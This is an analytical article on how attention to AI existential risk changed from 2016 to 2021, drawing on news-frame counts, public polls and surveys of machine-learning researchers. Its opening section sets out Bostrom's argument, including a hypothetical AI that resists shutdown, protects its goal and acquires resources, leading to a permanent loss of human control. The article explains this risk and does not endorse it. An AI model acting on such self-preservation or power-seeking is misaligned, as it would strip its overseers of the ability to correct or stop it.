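# Concern about AI existential risk among elite and niche audiences, 2016–2021

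## The argument in 2016 and three accounts of what happened to it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The idea long predates the technology that now prompts it. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. For decades afterwards, the subject was mostly taken up by novelists, filmmakers and a handful of researchers. It reached the general press in 2014 and 2015, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned about it publicly, and drew strong attention again after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

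The years between are harder to interpret because general news outlets rarely covered the danger, while authors, foundations, university centres and think tanks kept working on it. Attention may have declined, or it may have moved from the mass public to smaller audiences. The danger may also never have been a mass concern, with interest growing inside the field's own institutions while the news covered other things. Which account is right depends partly on what counts as attention and on what there was to pay attention to.

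### The argument in five steps

By 2016 the argument had a fairly settled form, much of it due to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) supplied its two central theses, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced them to more readers.

1. Machines far more capable than people are possible. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and colleagues (2014), writing in the *Independent*, pointed out that no physical law stops particles from performing more advanced computations than those in a human brain. The usual terms are artificial general intelligence (AGI), for AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, and superintelligence, for AI that far exceeds them. A machine good at designing machines might cover the distance between the two quickly, by improving its own design again and again.

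2. High intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and such skill is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing malaria. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle. Bostrom added, more tentatively, that a simple and pointless goal is probably easier to build into a machine than human values are.

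3. Goals are hard to specify. Alignment is the name for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, gave the example of a self-driving car with the single instruction to reach the airport as quickly as possible: the passenger may arrive covered in vomit, and the car may have run someone over on the way. Every omission needs a further rule, and nobody has a complete list of what people care about.

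4. Almost any goal supplies reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown. Take a machine whose sole goal is to calculate the digits of pi. If someone switches it off, it calculates fewer digits. If someone rewrites its goal, the same happens, and with more computers it could calculate more. So it has reason to protect itself and its goal and to acquire hardware, though no programmer asked for any of that. Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence". A modest goal may not help: a machine told to make 32 paperclips could, if resources cost it nothing, go on using them indefinitely to check that there really are 32.

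5. Loss of control could therefore be permanent. People usually correct machines after the machines fail. A system that plans better than its operators, and has reason to prevent correction, may leave no second attempt. How people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves is the control problem.

None of these steps depends on when superintelligence arrives, but researchers argued over this point in *MIT Technology Review* in the autumn of 2016. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. Of those who answered, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and Etzioni concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the poll had contained no question about threats. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist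 at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had answered "more than 25 years" himself and was still worried. In his response, Etzioni still disagreed about the details of the argument but agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Torres quotes, raised a deeper objection. He argued that people who fear a machine takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom started from a very similar premise, since both deny that intelligence fixes an agent's goals. Pinker inferred that a capable machine need have no desire to dominate anyone. But Bostrom argued that a machine could seek power without that desire, because power is useful for nearly any other goal. They therefore disagreed about whether the machines people actually build will pursue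 goals in this open-ended way, and in 2016 no machine was nearly capable enough to test this. Bostrom thought the reasons for unlimited acquisition were clearest for a superintelligence without serious rivals. He conceded that if there were several of similar power, strategic considerations would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understood.

### The wave of 2014–2015 and the Asilomar conference

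*Superintelligence* drew academic notice, including a review by Brundage (2015), *Taking superintelligence seriously*, in the journal *Futures*, but the warnings of famous people reached a wider audience. In May 2014 Hawking and colleagues, prompted by a Johnny Depp film about a superhuman computer, wrote that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". In October Musk told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. In December Hawking said in an interview about the new software for his speech system that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* paired the remark with a more cheerful forecast from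 the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, turned the publicity into an organised effort. It held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 and released an open letter on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and thousands more followed. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists a sample of thirteen outlets that covered the letter. On 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million gift for research, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. By July, reviewers had picked 37 research teams from almost 300 proposals, as Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…*.

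That long list of signatures is good evidence of support for safety research but weak evidence of belief in the argument. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not contain the word "extinction" or "existential". It mentions "potential pitfalls" and calls for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want. Etzioni signed it less than two years before writing that experts saw no threat.

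The institute's next large meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced bolder language. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how participants revised a draft list in small groups and then voted. Each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of them. One principle, published in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), calls for efforts against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Participants could support this wording without agreeing on how large the impact would be, which may help explain why so many did. Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed, was openly uneasy about another principle, which opposes assuming any upper limit on what AI could do. He thought it hinted that superhuman AI was close, and so distracted from job losses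 and from terrorists who might use AI to kill.

Even at the height of this wave of concern, an ordinary reader of the *New York Times* would have encountered the subject only occasionally. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers more than three million of the newspaper's articles from 1986 to mid-2016. Paid workers labeled the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Yet the workers found only 231 mentions of that fear in thirty years, fewer than three in every hundred paragraphs, even though a mention counted if just one of three workers identified it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The study covers only one newspaper, so its results may not hold for the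 news as a whole.

### Kinds of attention, kinds of audience

Polls can measure attitude, which is what people say about an issue when asked, or salience, which is how much the issue occupies them without prompting. The two can diverge widely. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by the Centre for the Governance of AI, measured attitude with a question about the long-run effect of machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. About 34% expected harm on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that covered possible human extinction. *June Wave 1* (Jones and Saad, 2018), a Gallup telephone poll of 1,520 adults, measured salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Immigration got 14%, and "Advancement of Computers/Technology", the nearest category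 to AI, got less than 0.5%.

The Gallup question is an imperfect measure. Some scholars complain that it confuses an issue's importance with how much of a problem people currently think it is (Good Authority, 2024). A catastrophe that has not happened is bound to rank low on such a question. But remoteness cannot be the whole explanation, because the median respondent in the Centre's survey gave the machines in question a 54% chance of arriving by 2028.

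An issue with low salience among the public can still be highly salient in small groups. An elite audience consists of people with unusual influence over policy, money, research or opinion, such as officials, donors, leading scientists and editors. One example is the Asilomar meeting, whose guests included Musk, the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis and Alphabet's chairman, Eric Schmidt. About 150 people attended, according to IIIM (2017), an institute whose director was among them. A niche audience is a small public that follows a subject closely, whether or not it has influence. Readers of LessWrong, a discussion site where a yearly review of the AI alignment literature began in 2016, were one such audience. Political scientists call such groups "issue publics" and find that they can have more influence than their numbers suggest, because their members write letters, give money and persist.

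The most important niche audience here is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Timelines Wiki dates its closer ties with AI safety researchers to 2013. Many effective altruists came to hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of the present. Longtermists count everyone who might have lived afterwards as part of the loss from extinction, so even a small reduction in its probability can outweigh a large and certain benefit today. They may think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still rank it among their top priorities, and they have no reason to change that ranking when newspapers lose interest. The movement also had money behind it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and at that point the niche and elite audiences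 become harder to tell apart.

### Three accounts and their predictions

The three accounts are retreat (attention receded everywhere), migration (attention moved from the mass public to smaller audiences) and in-house growth (the concern was always a minority one and grew within its own institutions). They lead to different expectations for the years 2016 to 2021.

| Evidence | Retreat | Migration | In-house growth |
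|---|---|---|---|
| News counts | Coverage of the danger shrinks in general and specialist outlets alike | Coverage falls from a clear peak in general news and rises in specialist outlets | Coverage is a small part of general news before, during and after 2014–2015 |
| Polls | Salience is near zero, and fewer people expect harm when asked | Concern falls among the public and rises in informed groups | Public attitudes hold steady at near-zero salience; strong concern appears mainly in groups close to the institutions |
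| Books | Few new titles, little notice | New titles for educated readers, many by newcomers to the subject | New titles by people already in the field by 2015 |
| Grants | Spending drops as the grants of 2015 run out | Spending rises after 2015, with new donors | Spending rises from a few committed donors to a connected set of recipients |
| Policy papers | Jobs, bias and weapons displace extinction | Officials and analysts without earlier ties take up the risk | The risk appears where people from the institutions wrote or advised |

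All three accounts are compatible with a falling share of general news after 2016, so that fall cannot settle which is right. The retreat account is the easiest to refute, because sustained growth in any one of the smaller audiences would disprove it. Some early evidence already counted against it. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) counted more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes in 2016, whereas two institutes had done almost all the work in 2014.

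Migration and in-house growth are harder to separate, because under either account there would be small groups that care a great deal by 2021. The accounts differ in where the concern started and who carried it. Migration requires a mass public that once had the concern and newcomers who picked it up, and 231 mentions in thirty years of the *New York Times* is poor support for such a public. In-house growth requires institutions older than the wave, and these existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California dates from 2000, under an earlier name, and Bostrom's institute in Oxford from 2005. But in-house growth also requires that the later books, grants and policy papers trace back to the same people and the same money, and a civil servant or editor who reached the argument independently would count against it. Different accounts may hold for different audiences. The public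 may have dropped a subject it had barely taken up, while the institutions grew for reasons of their own and only then began to persuade outsiders. In that case, the dates when outsiders became concerned would be more informative than any total.

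## How little general attention there was: news counts and opinion polls

Fast and Horvitz's count of *New York Times* articles ends in mid-2016, so it misses most of the 2016–2021 period. The largest count covering the later years is *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It draws on English-language articles in the commercial archive LexisNexis that American national, newswire and trade sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of 7.9 million articles from 325 sources, 125,567 mentioned AI.

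The analysts counted how many of those articles used one of four frames, or recurring ways of presenting a subject. The "competition" frame, which presents AI as a race between countries or companies, appeared in 1,702 articles. "World without work" (AI as a destroyer of jobs) appeared in 688, "economic gold rush" (AI as a source of wealth) in 670, and "killer robots" (AI as a weapon that picks its own targets) in 480. Only 2.6% of the articles that mentioned AI used any of the four frames. Most of the others were company news, advertising or passing references.

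### A falling share and a rising count

As a share of AI articles, the killer robots frame peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four, at 0.2%. This drop doesn't by itself confirm the retreat account, because a share also falls when the total grows, and the total number of AI articles was growing very fast. Imbrie and colleagues found 728 competition articles in 2020 and put them at 1.3% of all AI articles, so there were about 728 ÷ 0.013, or 56,000, AI articles that year, nearly half of the total for all nine years.

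The 96 articles about killer robots in 2020 were a tiny part of 56,000 articles, but they were twice the yearly average for the previous eight years. The nine-year total was 480, which leaves 384 for the years before 2020, or 48 a year. The same subtraction gives the earlier average for AI articles in general.

| | Yearly average, 2012–2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI | about 8,700 | about 56,000 |
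| Articles with the killer-robots frame | 48 | 96 |
| Share | about 0.55% | about 0.17% |

The frame's share fell by roughly two thirds, while the number of articles using it was double the earlier average. That average doesn't show individual years, and 2015 or 2017 may well have had more than 96 such articles. The analysts also did not adjust for changes in what LexisNexis held, and some outlets appear in their data only in 2020, so part of the jump in both counts may come from a bigger archive. Still, the fall from 2015 to 2020 was in share, and the figures are not evidence that editors stopped running such stories.

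The make-up of the archive affects the measured level of coverage as well as the trend. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43% of the articles that mentioned AI. Companies rarely mention autonomous weapons in product announcements, and PR Newswire used the killer-robots frame in fewer than one in a thousand of its AI articles. The *New York Times* supplied only 3% of the AI articles but 121 of the 480 that used the frame. About three in every hundred of its AI articles used it, so the newspaper's readers met the frame far more often than the figure of 0.2% suggests. The archive did not include the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* or *MIT Technology Review*.

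A bigger difficulty for anyone interested in existential risk is that the analysts' search combined it with the debate about weapons. An article counted as "killer robots" if it mentioned AI along with any term from a list. Most of the terms belong to the weapons debate, such as "slaughterbots", "laws of war" and "Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons", but the list also includes "threat to humanity" and "existential risk". A report on a disarmament meeting in Geneva and a report on Bostrom's argument would both have counted as "killer robots", although a ban on autonomous weapons would do nothing about the control problem. The terms the analysts list do not include "superintelligence" or "extinction".

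They explain the trend in terms of weapons, connecting the 2015 peak with the activity of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and a smaller rise in 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a short film about murderous drones that went viral that year. Killer-robot articles mentioned Elon Musk more often than anyone else, but this doesn't help separate coverage of weapons from coverage of existential risk, because Musk campaigned on both.

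The keyword searches also missed some articles. The analysts read a sample of 250 as a check and found six (2.4%) that the searches should have caught. They consider this error rate low, and for most purposes it is, but if it is typical of the whole collection, the searches missed around 3,000 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 they found. Six articles are too few for a good estimate. The absolute numbers are therefore rough and probably low, though the error rate may have been the same from year to year.

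### Smaller counts, closer reading

Human readers can classify articles better than a search for listed terms can, but they cover fewer articles. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) had three graduate students code a sample of 399 articles from five American newspapers, published between January 2009 and September 2018. Business was the main topic of 35% of the articles, and science and technology of 24%. "Threat" was the main topic of 34 articles, or 8.5%. The students also recorded every topic an article touched on, and by this measure threat was highest in 2018, three years after the peak that Imbrie and colleagues found for killer robots.

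The two results contradict each other less than they appear to. "Threat" is a broader category than autonomous weapons, and newspapers differ from an archive full of press releases. The peak years also rest on very different numbers of articles. Chuan and her co-authors sampled each year in proportion to its coverage, which gave them 24 articles from 2015 and 142 from 2018. One article more or less would have changed the 2015 result by four percentage points. The sample sizes also show that AI coverage in these newspapers grew about sixfold in three years, so a topic that kept the same share of coverage would have appeared in about six times as many articles.

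The readers also scored, on a three-point scale, how specifically each article discussed each risk it raised. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses and privacy scored highest. The threat to human existence scored low, along with "runaway train" and unforeseeable dangers. Newspaper readers were therefore often given the conclusion of the argument for AI risk without the reasoning behind it. An article that mentions Hawking's warning in its last paragraph is included in a count, but it would not have explained why a machine might resist being switched off.

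In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used an algorithm to group 3,098 articles by similar vocabulary. The articles were published in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between January 2010 and May 2021. None of the fourteen resulting groups is about existential risk, though there are groups for games, self-driving vehicles, health care and weapons (110 articles). The largest group, "robots in culture", has 691 articles, and its typical words include "fiction", "story" and "novel".

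That absence is limited evidence, because the algorithm puts each article into exactly one group, so a theme that comes up briefly in many kinds of article never forms a group of its own. Nguyen and Hekman also searched for risks directly, but only for four connected with data, and extinction was not one of them. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of the four, most often bias in data, followed by surveillance. Their study is better evidence of what the outlets did cover. The number of articles about governance and regulation rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and much of that coverage was about bias and privacy. Total AI coverage in the four outlets peaked in 2018 and then declined, so the low attention at the end of the decade was partly a drop in coverage of AI as a whole.

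In June 2023, Brigitte Nerlich searched the Nexis database for articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise from around 2017 (Nerlich 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, University of Nottingham blog). About 200 were in British newspapers, the first in 2007. That averages roughly a dozen a year across the whole British press, including the burst of coverage in spring 2023.

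The timing of the rise goes against the retreat account, but the results are hard to interpret because the search phrase is in the name of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Any article that quoted one of the centre's researchers on AI would match, even if the researcher wasn't discussing existential risk. The 2018 coverage that Nerlich describes, for example, was about a report on malicious uses of AI, such as by criminals, to which people from the centre contributed. The search also misses articles quoting Musk's "biggest existential threat" unless they also contain the search phrase. The rise after 2017 is therefore partly a rise in the visibility of the institutions, as one would expect from the in-house account. The names in the coverage also fit that account. According to Nerlich, the people who kept the subject in British newspapers between 2016 and 2021 were mostly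 Musk, Bostrom, Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, all of whom had been warning about it by 2015. The newcomer, Toby Ord, worked at Bostrom's institute.

Nerlich, who follows science in the press for a living, adds that when she started drafting her post in 2023, she had come across the word "alignment" only in connection with car tyres.

### Plenty of worry, when someone asks

Polls from the same years found a great deal of concern. In the spring of 2015, the Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 American adults by telephone how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In all, 44% were worried, 16% very and 28% somewhat. The poll came a few months after Hawking's and Musk's warnings, which may have caused the concern.

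The rest of the poll makes it doubtful that news coverage caused this worry. Only 12% of respondents had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, while 35% had heard nothing and 30% did not know the term. The share who were worried was about the same among those who had heard a lot (44%), a little (42%) and nothing (47%). Only about 120 people had heard a lot, so the figure for that group could easily be off by nine points. Education also complicates the comparison, since college graduates had heard more about AI but were much less worried (28%) than people who had not gone beyond high school (54%). News coverage might have raised concern among graduates and still left them less worried than people with less education. Even so, nearly half of the people who had heard nothing about the subject were worried about it, and they cannot have got that worry from the news.

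General pessimism about AI also long predated the wave of 2014–2015. In a 1987 poll, 39% of Americans surveyed said AI would do more harm than good. When Monmouth repeated the question in 2015, 42% said so.

Other pollsters asked about the danger between 2017 and 2019. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), by the research group AI Impacts, collects such results. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll of 2,200 people, 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. In a 2018 Brookings survey of 1,535 people, 32% considered AI a threat to humans and 24% did not. In a ScottRasmussen.com survey reported by the conservative commentary site Hot Air in *Poll* (2019), 57% of voters called AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. Monmouth asked its 2015 question again in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT.

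| Date | Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | Worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| 2017 | Morning Consult | Is AI humanity's greatest existential threat? | 50% agree, 31% disagree |
| 2018 | Brookings | Is AI a threat to humans? | 32% yes, 24% no |
| 2018 | Centre for the Governance of AI | Long-run effect on humanity of machines better than the median person at almost all jobs? | 12% "extremely bad", 22% "on balance bad" |
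| April 2019 | ScottRasmussen.com | Is AI a threat to the human race? | 57% at least somewhat |
| January 2023 | Monmouth | As in 2015 | 55% very or somewhat worried |

Only Monmouth asked the same question in two polls, so Monmouth University Poll (2023) is the best evidence of change. The eleven-point rise in worry is too large to attribute to sampling error, even with 805 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points in the second poll. The share who had heard a lot about AI almost tripled, to 35%, though these respondents were again about as worried as everyone else. Little else changed. In the second poll, 41% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015, and 73% thought it would hurt jobs and the economy, compared with 72%.

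It is harder to establish when the worry grew. It may have built up slowly over eight years or arrived with ChatGPT, which 60% of respondents had heard of. Question order may also have contributed to the increase, because in 2023 the interviewers had just asked about ChatGPT, news articles written by machines and cheating at school. Nobody asked the public the Monmouth question between 2016 and 2021, so the polls would have missed a dip followed by a recovery. They are still some evidence against both retreat and migration, which predict that public concern fell, because none of them recorded a fall.

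### Why worry and inattention go together

Yet hardly anyone in Gallup's 2018 poll named technology as the country's most important problem. Both kinds of poll can be right, because people can sincerely answer Monmouth's question without having considered it before the call. The question introduces the idea, films have shown people what it might look like, and "somewhat worried" is an easy answer to give. Gallup's question was open, so respondents had to think of a problem themselves. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at the Pew Research Center, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI is not "very front of mind" for the general public, and that pollsters have to account for this when they write questions.

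Several findings from 2017 and 2018 confirm that many people knew little about AI. According to *General attitudes toward AI*, another chapter of the 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), nearly half of Americans told Morning Consult in 2017 that they were unfamiliar with AI, and half of the same respondents agreed that it was humanity's greatest existential threat. In the European Union, fewer than half of residents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year. When GovAI asked Americans which products used AI, most recognised that virtual assistants and driverless cars did, but most did not think that Google Search or Facebook's photo tagging did.

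The Centre's survey also helps show how much priority people gave AI, because it asked about other dangers too. Each respondent saw five risks from a list of fifteen, which the researchers had adapted from the World Economic Forum's report for that year. The researchers defined a global risk as something that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents estimated how likely each risk was within ten years and how bad it would be. They rated AI and synthetic biology among the less likely and less severe risks, and put extreme weather, natural disasters and cyber attacks near the top.

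Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who ran the survey, offered two explanations. The average American may not have thought AI posed a substantial global risk, or people may have been concerned about the long run but expected nothing terrible within ten years. The second explanation fits the 12% who said "extremely bad" well, because they were answering a question about the long run. It fits less well with the respondents' short timetable, because people would have to believe that the machines would arrive soon but the harm would come much later.

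A third possibility is that most respondents had no settled view and the numbers should not be given much weight. Taken literally, the answers implied that about eight of the fifteen catastrophes would happen within a decade, and Zhang and Dafoe suspected that respondents had clustered around the middle option, 40–60%. AI therefore ranked low only relative to the other catastrophes. The survey results imply that respondents gave it a probability of around 43%, which would be very high if it were a considered estimate.

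### What the wording does

The form of the question matters a lot, as one would expect if many people make up their answers on the spot. The Rasmussen figures, 57% and 43%, add up to 100%, so no one is recorded as unsure. In the Brookings survey, 44% took neither side. Some of the apparent jump from 32% to 57% between the two polls, which came out only about a year apart, must come from people who would have declined to choose if they could. When Pew offers "not sure" as an answer to questions about AI, Yam said, up to a fifth of respondents or slightly more choose it.

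Morning Consult's question has a different weakness. The pollster asked people to agree or disagree with a strong statement, and some respondents will agree with almost any statement. In the same poll, 51% supported further AI research and 41% thought AI was safe. Some people evidently agreed that AI was the greatest threat to human existence and also supported further research on it. One can hold both opinions, as many safety researchers do, but this is unlikely to explain so large an overlap. In a mail survey, also from 2017, Northeastern University and Gallup asked instead about daily life over the next ten years. Three quarters of respondents expected AI to change how people live and work, and 77% of these expected the change to be positive.

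Numerical estimates are no more reliable. AI Impacts lists two polls from spring 2023 that asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The median answer was 1% over the next hundred years in a poll by the research firm Public First, and 15% by 2100 in one by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. The Public First poll offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest. The fifteenfold difference between these polls, taken within three months of each other, is very little evidence that people changed their minds.

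AI's low ranking among possible dangers, by contrast, had not changed since 2018. Public First's respondents rated seven dangers over the next fifty years. AI came sixth for worry, although 56% were worried about it, and last for the risk of causing a breakdown of civilisation. In an April 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, 71% said that in their daily lives they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. ChatGPT had already made AI front-page news by then, so people had probably worried no more in 2018.

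### The polls of 2026

More recent results suggest how concerned the public is when the news does cover the danger. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The question is close to Monmouth's and both pollsters used the telephone, so the figures are roughly comparable: 44% in 2015, 55% at the start of 2023 and 73% in 2026. The share giving the strongest answer grew faster than the total, from 16% "very worried" to 25%, and then to 38% "very concerned". Wording accounts for some of the last increase, since "concerned" is milder than "worried" and "could potentially threaten" is very cautious.

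In another 2026 survey, YouGov asked a more strongly worded question that did not name AI: whether people were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race". 41% were concerned, 32 points below the Quinnipiac result and slightly below Monmouth's from 2015. Without accounting for the different questions, comparing Monmouth's result with Quinnipiac's would suggest that concern had risen sharply, while comparing it with YouGov's would suggest that it had barely changed.

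Questions that stayed the same also show an increase, however, so the direction is not really in doubt. Pew Research Center (2026) asks each year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The question is not about extinction, and Pew changed the wording slightly after the first year. But the series is one of the few that begins before ChatGPT, and nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. This makes it more likely that the rise in Monmouth's figure also came late.

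Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. Offering a middle answer, which 37% chose in Pew's latest poll, greatly changed the size of each group but not which was larger. Roser excluded polls of volunteers who sign up online because these can be badly wrong. Much of the evidence from 2017 to 2019 comes from online surveys, so an equally strict standard might leave little from those years except the telephone and mail polls. Other polls from autumn 2026 had similar results. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share at 64%, and in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two thirds of respondents see at least a moderate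 risk.

Concern has also begun to follow political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI doing the harm, which is closer to the concern that Bostrom described. The older polls didn't separate the two, so some of the people who told Monmouth in 2015 that they feared for the human race may have been thinking of AI used by humans, such as in drones.

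Even so, attention has lagged behind belief in the risk. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Gallup's 2018 poll had room for only one problem, so the 6% does not measure growth since then. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, leaving about 2% who did both. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, barely more than the 6% among all voters.

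## What AI researchers, business leaders and effective altruists said in surveys

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers. In May and June 2016 they emailed 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading conferences the year before, and 352 replied (21%). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of such machines on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", for which the example was human extinction. The median probability was 5% for the worst outcome, and 20% and 25% for the two good ones.

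Two later surveys sampled authors from the same conferences. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put a similar question to researchers in the autumn of 2019, and the median of 373 answers was 2% (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Grace and others used nearly the original wording for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). They contacted about 4,271 authors and got 738 responses (17%) between 12 June and 3 August 2022, about four months before ChatGPT's release. The median was again 5%.

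The drop to 2% may be partly due to a new definition. Zhang's group asked most respondents about machines that outdo the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a less demanding standard than beating everyone at everything. But some respondents had also taken part in 2016 and saw the old definition, and their outlook did not differ significantly from everyone else's. There were at most 84 of them, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. People also tend to give round numbers, so a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 2%. The average expectation, on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good), barely changed, from 0.52 in 2016 to 0.59 in 2019.

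### Alarm or indifference

A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. One reader of Grace's March 2023 post *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, which plots every answer, called the results "shocking" and "appalling".

The same data can also support the opposite reading. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the worst outcome at 0%, and few of the 2016 respondents answered as if they expected their own field to cause a catastrophe. In 2016, Grace and colleagues showed respondents an excerpt in which Stuart Russell states the third and fourth steps of the argument, on badly specified goals and self-protection. About 70% thought the problem he described was at least moderately important, but 63% thought it was less valuable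 to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and only 8% thought it was more valuable. Respondents may have given it lower priority partly because the problem seemed far off, since their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years.

The 5% median was probably not an artefact of the question's format, which had respondents divide 100% among five boxes and may have led them to put a little in each. AI Impacts partly tested for this effect in 2022 by asking some respondents directly for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was again 5%.

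Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome through human inability to control AI. The median was 10%, higher than for the broader question, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts suggests that the difference was noise, or that a specific scenario seems likelier to people than a general one. Wording made an even bigger difference to questions about timing. In 2016, researchers expected machines to outdo people at every task in 45 years but to automate every occupation in 122. Because the answers depend so much on wording, they can't be summarized much more precisely than "low but not negligible".

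### What changed between 2016 and 2022

Most of the other answers about risk changed, all in the same direction, so the steady median is a poor measure of how opinion in the field changed.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 14% |
| Russell's problem is important, very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% |
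| It is more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI | 8% | 27% |
| It is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% |

The mean rose by five points while the median did not change. Respondents in the lower half gave 5% or less in both years, so they can account for at most half of that rise. The rest must come from the more concerned upper half, who gave higher figures than their counterparts in 2016. Figures in individual rows of the table are imprecise because many questions went to random subsets of respondents, but shifts of about twenty points are unlikely to be due to chance.

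Concern about the two steps in Russell's excerpt grew among researchers, but their expectations of a sudden leap in machine ability changed little. In both surveys, about half thought there was at least an even chance that AI would set off an explosion of technical progress, and the median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years of matching them.

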